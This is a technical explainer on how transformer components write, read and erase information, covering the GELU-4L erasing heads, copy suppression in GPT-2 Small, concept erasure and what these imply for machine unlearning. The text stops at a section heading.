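# Erasure mechanisms that arise inside neural networks, and what they imply for unlearning

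## How the parts of a transformer write, read and erase information

Transformer language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, build each prediction by adding together the outputs of many small parts. During training, some of these parts come to cancel or reduce what earlier parts contributed. This happens without anyone designing it, as training adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, to predict text better. People also erase information from networks deliberately, either by editing a concept such as gender out of a model's internal activity or by training a finished model further so that it loses some body of knowledge, which is the aim of machine unlearning. Both the learned and the deliberate kind are called "erasure", but it is not obvious that they are closely related. Deciding whether they are requires a precise account of what a part of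 a network can do to information.

### The residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. It starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, which has 1,600 entries in the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Each layer then computes another vector of the same length and adds it to the running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. They treat it as a channel that does no processing itself and through which all the layers communicate.

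Anything that adds a vector to the stream counts as a component. That may be an attention head, a whole MLP layer (the other main building block, short for multi-layer perceptron) or a single neuron inside one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the stream at one position after $\ell$ layers as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_k + m_k\right)$$

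where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add and $m_k$ is what its MLP adds. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a step that rescales the stream before each component uses it. For any one input the rescaling is close to multiplication by a fixed number, so the sum is a good approximation.

In this field, "reading" means matrix multiplication and "writing" means addition. An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the stream at each position up to the current one by a matrix $W_V$, which shrinks it to perhaps 64 or 128 numbers. It then takes a weighted average of the results, with weights that depend on how well the positions match, multiplies this average by a second matrix $W_O$ to return it to full width, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The averaging weights determine where the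 information comes from, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines how the head transforms it. An MLP neuron works within a single position. It takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights $w_{in}$, applies a nonlinear function (in the simplest case, one that turns negative values into zero), and adds the result times its output weights $w_{out}$ to the stream.

A component therefore reads information along particular directions, meaning lines in the space of possible activations along which the network may encode something. It cannot overwrite that information, because layers in an ordinary transformer can only add to the state. Elhage and colleagues point out that information persists once a layer has added it unless another layer actively deletes it, which requires computing the unwanted vector and adding its negative. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally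 Robust*, built an experimental transformer whose layers can overwrite information. Before writing, each layer subtracts the part of the state that lies along a direction it has learned.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Apart from the rescaling, each token's logit is the dot product of the final stream with that token's row in the unembedding. A component raises the logit of "Paris" by writing a vector that points along the row for "Paris", and lowers it by writing one that points the opposite way.

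A researcher can apply the unembedding at an earlier layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and called the method the logit lens. The outputs at middle layers looked like rough drafts of the final prediction. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess partway through was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens in effect sets to zero everything the remaining layers would have added.

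The logit lens is convenient but easy to trust too much. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often just the input token. Their tuned lens corrects much of this by learning, for each layer, a separate translation into the final layer's format. Neither lens can show that information is absent. In one of nostalgebraist's tests, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in a passage, yet the logit lens ranked it far down the list until the very last layers. The model must have held the word in some form all along, if only at the earlier positions. So when a token fades from the logit lens, a component may have deleted something, or the information may lie along directions that the unembedding does not pick up.

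### Two ways to measure what a component does

Because the final stream is a sum, so is every logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the logit of a token $t$ as

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_i u_t \cdot c_i + b_t$$

where $c_i$ is the output of component $i$, $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding after allowing for normalisation, and $b_t$ is a constant for the input in question. The term $u_t \cdot c_i$ is the component's direct effect: what its output adds to the logit when all other components are held fixed. It is cheap to compute, since one run of the model gives the direct effects of every component at once. It also misses everything a component does by feeding later ones.

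The alternative is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something else and running the rest of the model. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different text. The choice of replacement matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most components, because later layers may have come to depend on the component's usual output as a constant background. The experiments in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept a chosen set of components, called a circuit, and ablated the others. The circuits kept an accuracy of between 0.14 and 0.68 with mean ablation, while zero ablation brought the larger models close to total collapse. Resampling avoids unnatural values but is noisy, since the substitute carries content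 of its own. For this reason, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) averaged over substitutes from 15 other prompts in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of a model with 7 billion parameters.

McGrath and colleagues use the language of causal inference to define two ways to measure how ablating a component affects a logit. The total effect is the change in the logit when the component is set to a substitute value and later components are free to respond. The direct effect is the change when the component is set to the same value but every other component is held at its output from the undisturbed run. *Successor Heads* (2023) gives a practical way to measure a head's direct effect by running the model normally until the end, then subtracting the head's output from the residual stream and adding the ablated output in its place.

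Rushing and Nanda give a small example in which the two come apart. A head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct next token. When they ablate it, the logit ought to fall by 0.5, and it falls by only 0.2. Later components have made up the other 0.3. One way for this to happen is that a later neuron was contributing −0.3 all along, in response to the head, so that the pair was only ever worth 0.2. With the head gone the neuron falls silent, and the logit loses the 0.5 but gets back the 0.3. Or a second head, idle until then, may have started to contribute 0.3 once the first was out of action. The numbers are identical. (Both count as self-repair, the general name for changes in later components that offset part of an ablation.)

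A toy model from McGrath and colleagues shows the two possibilities in their extreme forms. An early variable $w$ carries some input $u$, and the output is $x = w + f(w, u)$. If $f = -w$, the output is always zero. If $f$ is zero when $w$ is intact and equals $u$ when $w$ is ablated, the output is always $u$. Ablating $w$ has no total effect in either case, although the information reaches the output only in the second. A total effect near zero is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing, and a large direct effect is poor evidence that its contribution survives.

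### The memory-management conjecture

Elhage and colleagues suggested that some neurons and heads may do a kind of memory management, clearing dimensions that other layers had set, perhaps because space in the stream is in such high demand. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and an equal number of neurons in later layers read from the same stream. The starting vectors and the unembedding use only a small share of the dimensions, which leaves most of them free for passing messages between layers, but demand still far exceeds supply. A message that stays in the stream after the last component that needs it takes up room that others could use.

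They pointed to two signs, both properties of the weights. Some MLP neurons have input and output weights with a very negative cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for vectors in the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. An ideal case shows why this looks like deletion. The neuron's input weights are a vector $w$ of length one, its output weights are exactly $-w$, and its nonlinear function passes positive numbers unchanged. If the stream $h$ has a positive amount $w \cdot h$ along $w$, the neuron adds $-(w \cdot h)\,w$, which leaves zero in that direction. If the amount is negative, the neuron adds nothing, so it deletes only positive amounts.

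Large negative eigenvalues in $W_O W_V$ suggest that an attention head erases information, provided the head attends mainly to the current token. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scale factor. A head that attends wholly to its own position adds $\lambda$ times whatever already lies along such a direction, which leaves $1 + \lambda$ times the original. Nothing remains at $\lambda = -1$, half remains at −0.5, and at −2 the original remains with its sign reversed, so a large negative eigenvalue does not always mean complete erasure. A head that attended elsewhere would write the negative of another position's content, which need not cancel anything at the current position.

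Elhage and colleagues presented all this as a conjecture. They had seen "hints" of it, in a paper that mainly analyzed toy models without MLP layers. They added that the same components might delete information only under certain conditions, which would make them part of a computation and not just housekeeping. We cannot tell which reading is right from the weights, because they show what a component would do to a given direction but not whether an earlier component had written anything there.

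Training could favour erasure even when the residual stream has room to spare. Vemula describes the stream as having two conflicting uses: it holds intermediate work, and the unembedding decodes it into the answer at the end. Leftover intermediate work could therefore distort the answer, which would be reason enough for training to favour a component that removes it. A shortage of space does not guarantee erasure either. *Toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment in which small models with a narrowed residual stream were expected to drop information about a coin once it no longer helped prediction. Narrowing alone did not have that effect, probably because the attention layer could work the information out again from the context. This one toy experiment leaves open whether larger models delete what they have written, but it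 is evidence against the idea that a narrow stream is enough to make them do so.

### What counts as internal erasure

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) made the conjecture testable by describing erasure as three steps. A component writes its output to the residual stream, later components read and use it, and then another component removes it by reading the direction the first component wrote and writing its negative. This last step is the essential one for identifying an eraser.

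To erase an earlier component's output, a later component must read that output and write its opposite. Suppose one head writes a certain vector whenever the word "France" appears, and a later head writes the opposite vector. The later head may be reading the first head's output and cancelling it, or it may be responding directly to "France", in which case it would write its vector even if the first head wrote nothing. Opposite outputs are also common without erasure. *RACE* (2026), a paper on estimating what individual neurons do, describes how parts of the outputs of neurons in one module can cancel when the module adds them up. These neurons can't be erasing each other, because neurons in the same layer compute in parallel and cannot read each other's outputs.

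Janiak and colleagues test whether one attention head erases another's output by removing the first head's output from the second head's input and checking what the second then writes. They subtract the first head's output from a copy of the residual stream and use that copy to compute the second head's input, leaving the stream itself unchanged. If the suspected eraser's opposing output disappears, the first head's output was causing it, but if the suspected eraser still writes the opposite vector, it was not responding to the first head.

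### Erasing, suppressing and removing a fact

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A head in layer 10 writes a direction that represents Paris at the last position, and a component in layer 15 reads that direction and writes its negative. This is internal erasure, and after layer 15 no component can read Paris from that direction at that position. The weights do not change, however, so the next prompt about France will trigger the same write in layer 10. Even within the same run, the residual stream may still carry the fact in other directions or at other positions.

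Output suppression means lowering a token's logit, whether or not any information is removed. A component could suppress "Paris" by adding the same push against that token on every prompt, without reading anything about France. The model might then name Lyon as the capital of France but still answer "Seine" when asked which river runs through the capital, because that answer depends on knowing that the capital is Paris but does not require the model to output "Paris". Erasure can also suppress an output. If the direction a component cancels lies along the unembedding row for "Paris", cancelling it lowers that token's logit. If the unembedding does not read that direction, cancelling it has no direct effect on any logit.

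Knowledge removal concerns the weights and has to meet a much stricter standard. After the change, nobody should be able to recover the knowledge with less effort than it would take to teach it to the model afresh. No number of questions about France can establish this, because a model that only suppresses the knowledge would also answer them wrongly. Brief further training is a better test. If training on a few related facts brings back "Paris" in fewer steps than it would in a model that had never encountered that fact, the weights still held something that made recovery easier.

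### Erasure from outside

Concept erasure is an outside edit to a model's activations that is meant to make a chosen concept unreadable from them. In the simplest version, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations, takes the direction $w$ that the probe relies on, and replaces the stream $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

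which is the subtraction the ideal neuron above performs, except that it works on both sides and a person has chosen the direction. Iterative nullspace projection, a method that Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, repeats the step with fresh probes, because one subtraction may leave the concept readable in some other way. Fairness is one reason to want this: software that ranks job applicants should not be able to pick up their gender from a model's activations. Another is to learn what a model uses. In amnesic probing, researchers erase a concept and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour does not show the concept was idle, since the model may hold a second copy or reach the same result by another route, and that an imperfect erasure can also damage neighbouring concepts.

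Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons for doing this: privacy law, including the "right to be forgotten", copyrighted text in the training data, and knowledge that helps people do harm. Ideally, developers would retrain the model without the unwanted data, and unlearning theory uses that retrained model as the standard for judging other methods. Retraining a large language model is too expensive, so developers adjust the finished weights instead. Some methods train the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability, while others, such as RMU, disturb its internal activations on that text. The survey describes the aim as to "remove or suppress" information, which leaves open whether the information is gone or only hidden.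 Suppression may be enough for a company that offers a model only through its own website, but a company that publishes the weights has less reason to accept it, since anyone who downloads them can continue the training.

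## Attention heads that cancel an earlier head's output

The best-documented case of internal erasure comes from GELU-4L, a very small model with four layers, eight attention heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, trained it on 22 billion tokens, about four-fifths web text and the rest Python code. Janiak and colleagues searched it for the three steps of erasure: write, use and erase.

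### Measuring how much of an output is left

To follow a component's output through the model, they defined the projection ratio

$$PR(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

which gives the proportion of the vector $b$ that is present in the vector $a$. Here $b$ is the output of the head under study. If $a$ is the residual stream at some later point, a ratio of 1 means that the head's output is still there in full, and 0 means that the stream contains nothing along that direction. If $a$ is the output of another component, a negative ratio means that this component writes against the head.

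Suppose a head writes $b = (2, 0)$ and the stream afterwards is $(2, 1)$, where the 1 comes from some other component. The ratio is $(2 \times 2 + 1 \times 0)/4 = 1$. Later heads then add $(-1.8, 0.3)$, which leaves $(0.2, 1.3)$, and the ratio falls to $0.4/4 = 0.1$. The later heads' own ratio is $-3.6/4 = -0.9$. Because dot products add, so do the ratios, and a researcher can work out how much of a drop each component caused. The 0.3 comes from other work the same heads are doing and does not affect the ratio. If some component had already copied the content into the second dimension, the ratio would still be 0.1, so a low ratio shows only that a vector has gone from its original direction.

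Janiak and colleagues ran the model on 300 random samples of its training text, each 1,024 tokens long, and tracked the output of every component. The most striking result was for head 2 in layer 0, or L0H2 (numbering starts from zero), whose ratio is about 1 after it writes and stays there through layer 1. After the layer 2 attention heads add their outputs, the median ratio is 0.12. Six of those eight heads together remove a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output. In a quarter of cases they remove less than 70%, and in another quarter they subtract at least 113% of what L0H2 wrote. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers attributed most of this variation to the position in the text rather than the text itself.

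### Why the patching experiment shows causation

A negative ratio alone does not show that these six heads erase L0H2's output, because they and L0H2 might be responding in opposite directions to a shared cause. One possible shared cause is the positional embedding, which GELU-4L adds to the residual stream before the first layer.

To test for this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the layer-2 heads' value input, which supplies the content that a head moves. This cuts only the direct path from L0H2 to those heads, known as V-composition. The layer-2 heads still attended to the same positions, and the position vectors were still available to them in the stream.

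With the path cut, the six heads mostly stopped cancelling L0H2's output. The median ratio after layer 2's attention was 0.91, compared with 0.12 normally, and the median for the individual erasing heads moved close to zero. The experiment changed only one input, so the change in the heads' output must come from the missing vector. Janiak and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path. The rest could be a response to position, or to components in between that had read L0H2's output. The ratio also fell further after layer 2, which suggests that later components do some erasing too.

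This is good evidence for the first and third steps. The evidence for the second step, use, is weaker because the experiments do not identify any component that depends on L0H2's output before layer 2 removes it. The researchers were unsure what L0H2 does, but they thought it resembled heads in other small models that carry information about position.

### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

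Scoring a component by its direct effect is usually called direct logit attribution. When later heads erase an earlier head's output, this method gives the earlier head a score for the contribution that the later heads remove, and gives those heads a score of the opposite sign. Both scores are correct as direct effects, but it is a mistake to read them as two separate influences on the prediction.

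To measure the problem, Janiak and colleagues compared the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 text samples, which gave roughly 30,000 comparisons. For each one they calculated how far L0H2 appeared to favour the first token over the second. They did the same for the erasing heads, counting only the part of those heads' output that depended on reading L0H2. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.702, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613. For each extra 1.0 of logit difference attributed to L0H2, then, the erasing heads removed about 0.61 on average. Perfect erasure would give −1 for both figures. In the earlier version, the correlation was only −0.159 when the researchers used the erasing heads' entire output, presumably because those heads also have other functions that obscure the effect. Someone who compared only the attribution scores of whole heads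 could easily miss the cancellation.

They then tried to build prompts that would make attribution go wrong. They picked four tokens whose unembedding directions line up with L0H2's output, and wrote a prompt for each that made the token a natural continuation.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the | bottom | top | 1.07 |
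| I went to university at Michigan | State | University | 1.89 |
| `class MyClass:` and then an indented `def` | `__` | `get` | 3.02 |
| The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist | Church | church | 0.94 |

On all four prompts, L0H2 appears to support the right answer. But when the researchers fed it a total of 300 samples of unrelated text of the same length, its apparent support hardly changed. If L0H2 had derived "bottom" from the cupboard sentence, its support for "bottom" should have dropped when the input was about something else. The researchers repeated the test on the four other heads with the highest attribution scores for each prompt, and those scores changed drastically.

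Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not contribute directly to these predictions, but swapping the input shows only that L0H2 is not using the prompt. A head that pushed towards "bottom" on every input would still raise the logit of "bottom", much as a fixed bias would, if the push lasted to the end of the network. The projection and patching results show that most of L0H2's push does not last that long.

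The researchers also built the prompts to make the method fail, so the results don't show how often it fails in ordinary use. They recommend averaging attribution scores over prompts with different correct answers, which tends to cancel a fixed push, and checking the scores by patching.

### Freed space or a cancelled constant

The study describes its result as memory management, following the conjecture that components clear directions to make room for other components. If so, something should use the cleared direction afterwards. The earlier version listed this use as a fourth step, in which later components write something new along the direction or the unembedding reads it, and left it for future work. The published version has only three steps.

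L0H2's apparent contribution is almost the same on all four prompts, so it may be writing nearly the same vector whatever the text. A constant vector carries no information about the text, and later components can allow for it with a fixed offset, so removing it would free little room for other information. If L0H2 does write a nearly constant vector, the layer-2 heads would be correcting an offset rather than deleting something the model had computed.

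None of the other results rules this out. Suppose L0H2 always wrote $v$ and the erasing heads always responded with $-0.6v$. Attribution scores would still vary between comparisons because the token pairs differ, and the two sets of scores would be perfectly anticorrelated. Cutting the value path would eliminate the response, as it did in the experiment. A constant would even be easier to cancel, because any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the heads could cancel it wherever they attended.

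On the other hand, the substitute texts were the same length as the prompts, so L0H2's output was always measured at the same positions. A head could pass this test while writing something different at each position, and so carrying real information about position. The test also covered only four token comparisons, in a space of 512 dimensions. Janiak and colleagues do not report a better test, which would subtract L0H2's average output at each position and check whether the layer-2 heads also cancel what remains.

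Space in the residual stream may not be scarce. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the same architecture as the smallest GPT-2 and estimated how many dimensions its stream effectively uses, based on how the stream's variance is spread. After setting aside a few extreme coordinates, the estimate was roughly 170 to 195 of 768 dimensions through the middle layers, and the subspace was much the same at each depth. This makes a severe shortage seem unlikely, but it is not decisive, because a measure based on variance can miss faint signals that the model still uses.

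*Copy Suppression* (2023) reports a more direct test of how much stale content harms a model's predictions. Deleting the original token vectors from GPT-2 Small's residual stream just after the first MLP layer lowered the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) from 3.047 to 3.044. The later layers evidently do not need those vectors, but removing them brings almost no benefit either.

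The heads may instead exist to stop leftover intermediate results from distorting the prediction. L0H2's output lines up with the unembedding directions for "bottom" and "State", so leaving it in the residual stream would push the model towards those words on every prompt. There is much stronger evidence that the cancellation happens than for any explanation of its purpose. This explanation seems to me the more likely one for GELU-4L, though nobody has tested it against the alternatives.

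### Evidence from larger models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the whole experiment in a larger model, which would mean following one head's output, finding the later heads that remove it, and cutting the path between them. Nor has anyone reported a failed replication. Several studies have found other kinds of cancellation in larger models, and these help show which parts of the GELU-4L result might generalise.

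The strongest causal evidence concerns neighbouring layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer's output tends to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Multiplying the cosine by the later output's length divided by the earlier one's gives the projection ratio, so if the lengths were equal, the later layer would remove about 20% of the earlier layer's output. When the researchers scaled a layer's output up or down in the next layer's input, the opposition grew or shrank nearly in proportion, so the next layer is responding to that output.

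In this effect, MLP layers do most of the correcting, while attention layers tend to reinforce one another, so it is not a larger-scale version of the GELU-4L mechanism. The effect is also absent in GPT-2, whose design GELU-4L follows. That absence is not evidence against Janiak and colleagues' finding, because a comparison of whole layers could easily miss a few heads cancelling the output of a single earlier head.

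Patrawala and colleagues point out that their result is puzzling if the purpose of cancellation is to free space. If a layer immediately reverses the previous layer's output, only one layer can use that output, whereas waiting would let several layers use it. They suggest that one layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next removes those that do not fit the context. For the token "202" inside "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this hypothesis, but it fits their finding that corrections become more frequent later in a text, where more context is available. A mechanism that only cancelled a constant would not obviously explain that finding.

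The evidence from the largest model is also the least specific. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it was added to in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten mathematics problems. The similarity was negative for most layers in the first half, then abruptly turned positive around the middle, after which layers strengthened what was already in the stream. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends the measure to other models and treats the switch as one marker of how much of a model's depth is useful. A negative cosine with the whole stream does not identify which earlier output a layer is removing. As Csordás and colleagues note, the measure also misses new information that a layer writes while it erases.

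The closest parallel to L0H2 involves much larger vectors. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first, develop massive activations, which are values in a few dimensions that are orders of magnitude above normal. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One or two early MLP layers write the values, which stay almost unchanged in the residual stream until one or more blocks near the end cancel them by writing values of matching size and opposite sign. These late blocks are often MLP layers, but they include an attention layer in four of the seven models, and in Qwen3 14B the only one is an attention layer.

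These vectors are nearly constant, but the model does use them. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the first MLP layer's output at the opening token of Llama 3 8B, and the model's attention sinks (tokens that draw heavy attention from many heads regardless of their meaning) disappeared. So a model can benefit from writing a vector and later cancelling it, even if the vector carries no information about the text. L0H2 might have a similar role. Whether a model needs to write and cancel such large values depends on its architecture, though. Sun and colleagues found that a different arrangement of the normalisation steps suppressed massive activations while preserving the sinks, and the models predicted text just as well.

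## An attention head that suppresses copied words

The heads in GELU-4L that cancel L0H2's output may only be correcting a constant offset. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, head L10H7 lowers predictions that earlier layers have computed from the text itself. Researchers first noticed L10H7 because it seemed to make the model worse.

### Two heads that lowered the right answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name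 the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced one head's output at a time with the output it gives when the sentence contains three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other attention head. Replacing the output of L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, so the researchers called them name movers. Replacing the output of L10H7 or L11H10 increased the logit difference. These heads also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit, so the researchers called them negative name movers.

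A second test used the heads' weights. The researchers passed the residual stream at a name through a head's output matrices and the unembedding, then checked whether that name was among the top five logits. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for each name mover. For the negative name movers, the researchers flipped the sign of the matrices, and the name was then in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

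L10H7 and L11H10 lower "Mary", even though it is the correct answer. Other heads in the circuit work against "John", and *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes them as biasing the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues speculated that L10H7 and L11H10 help the model to "hedge", so that it receives a smaller penalty when it is wrong.

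Researchers at Anthropic had reported something similar earlier in 2022, in a study of induction heads. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "A B" has appeared and the text reaches "A" again, the head attends to the earlier "B" and raises its logit. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads, now called anti-induction heads, attended to the same place but lowered the logit of "B". When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on repeated sequences of random tokens, the negative name movers also lowered the logit of the correct next token, which suggested that their behaviour had little to do with names.

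### How the head suppresses "love"

*Copy Suppression*, by Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy, Cody Rushing, Thomas McGrath and Neel Nanda, explains both cases with one mechanism. The researchers studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training text, rather than on sentences built for a particular task.

The paper's main example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Components before layer 10 give "love" a high score at the position of "and", because it is already in the text and words that occur once tend to recur. L10H7 then attends from "and" back to "love" and writes a vector at "and" that points against the unembedding row for "love". This lowers the logit of "love" and leaves more probability for other words. For example, if "love" had a logit of 4.0 and "war" 3.5, "love" would be about 1.6 times as likely as "war". Lowering the logit of "love"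 by 1 would make "war" about 1.6 times as likely as "love".

Ordinary text contains many such cases. After "successfully stopped cocaine and", earlier layers predict "cocaine" again, and the head suppresses that prediction, which makes the correct word, "alcohol", more likely. After a sentence about a tourist area in Beijing, the words "A university in" lead earlier layers to predict "Beijing", but the text continues with "Northeastern".

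To see how common this is, the researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- A word already in the text was among the model's top ten predictions at the head's input, as measured by the logit lens.
- That word was one of the two that the head attended to most.
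- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three.

The mechanism also explains the IOI results. "Mary" is copied from earlier in the text, as "love" is. The name movers predict it, and L10H7 suppresses that prediction, though not by enough to change the model's answer. Copying gives the right answer in every sentence of the task, so a head that suppresses copying will always look harmful on it. Such a head will also look harmful on repeated random tokens, where the induction heads' copied prediction is correct by design.

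### Evidence from the weights

The researchers then checked whether L10H7's weights would produce this behaviour for the whole vocabulary. A head's attention circuit determines which tokens it attends to, and its output circuit determines what it writes when it attends to them.

For the output circuit they computed the matrix

$$W_U\, W_O W_V\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

where $W_E$ holds the starting vector of every token, $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP layer, $W_O W_V$ is the head's output transformation and $W_U$ is the unembedding. They included the first MLP layer because later parts of GPT-2 Small rely on its output, more than on the starting vectors, to identify a token. The matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each column gives the change in all the logits if the head attends entirely to one token, and the diagonal entry in that column is the change in that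 token's own logit.

For L10H7, 84.70% of the diagonal entries are among the ten most negative in their columns, and 98.86% are in the lowest 5%. Each column has about 50,000 entries, so a randomly chosen entry would be among the ten most negative about 0.02% of the time. A head that copies would have large positive numbers on the diagonal.

Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". Sometimes the head lowers a close relative of the attended word more than the word itself. On real text, the researchers looked at pairs of positions where the head's attention was above 10%. The attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of these pairs. In 42% of pairs it was in the top ten but not first, and in nine-tenths of those the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The researchers suggest that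 "semantic copy suppression" might be a better description.

For the attention circuit, the corresponding matrix is

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

where $W_{QK}$ turns the stream at two positions into a score for how strongly the head attends from one to the other. Each row answers a hypothetical question: if the stream at the current position contained only the prediction of one particular token, how strongly would the head attend to each possible earlier token? Copy suppression requires the highest score to go to the predicted token itself. It does so for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

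L10H7's attention depends on what the model is predicting, as copy suppression requires. This result could also have come from a head that attends to earlier copies of the current word, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its starting vectors and its unembedding, which makes the vector for "the next word is love" resemble the vector for "this word is love". But when the researchers replaced the prediction on the query side with the representation of a token that is actually present, the match became much weaker.

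These calculations use idealised inputs. On prompts where L10H7 mattered most, the researchers removed everything from the earlier position except the part that identifies the token, and the head's attention fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The head evidently also uses other information at that position. In many cases, attention also dropped when they simplified the query to a single predicted token.

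### What the 76.9% figure measures

To estimate how much of L10H7's behaviour is copy suppression, the researchers removed everything else the head does and measured how much of its effect remained. At each position, the head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each token it attends to. The researchers kept only the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted as the next word, and replaced the others with averages. They then reduced each remaining vector to its component along the attended token's unembedding vector, and kept that component only if it was negative. In the "love" example, almost all that remains is the push against "love".

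They compared the model's predictions before and after this ablation using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_t \pi(t)\log\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi'(t)}$$

Here $\pi(t)$ is the probability that the intact model gives token $t$, and $\pi'(t)$ is its probability after the ablation. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. As a baseline, the researchers mean-ablated the head's whole direct effect. With both divergences averaged over OpenWebText, the share of the effect explained is

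$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

The result was 76.9%, meaning that reducing the head to copy suppression moved the predictions 23.1% as far as ablating it did. Restricting only which tokens the head could draw on preserved 95.2% of its effect, while restricting only what it wrote preserved 81.1%. For the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most, applying both restrictions preserved 88.1%.

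The figure covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, but this accounts for most of the head's effect on the model's loss. Ablating the direct effect raised the loss by 0.0102, while ablating all the head's indirect effects through later components raised it by 0.0016.

However, the percentage depends heavily on the measure. The 76.9% score uses KL divergence, which counts any change in the predictions, whether or not it affects the correct word. Copy suppression accounted for 82% of the effect when measured by the net change in loss, but 45% when measured by the size of the change in loss on each prediction, ignoring its sign. These two figures differ so much partly because L10H7 raises the loss on almost as many predictions as it lowers it, and these changes offset each other in the net figure. Several other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% on parts of the KL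 test, although none scored as high as L10H7 overall, so 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if unrelated heads scored close to zero.

The ablation also used the attention weights that L10H7 had already computed, so it tested what the head writes when it attends to a predicted word, but not whether the prediction drew its attention there. In a stricter test, the researchers recomputed the attention paid to each word using only the part of the stream along that word's unembedding vector. This preserved just 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. The evidence is therefore stronger for what the head writes than for what triggers it, and the researchers say they cannot predict exactly when or how strongly it will act.

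### A prediction, not the knowledge behind it

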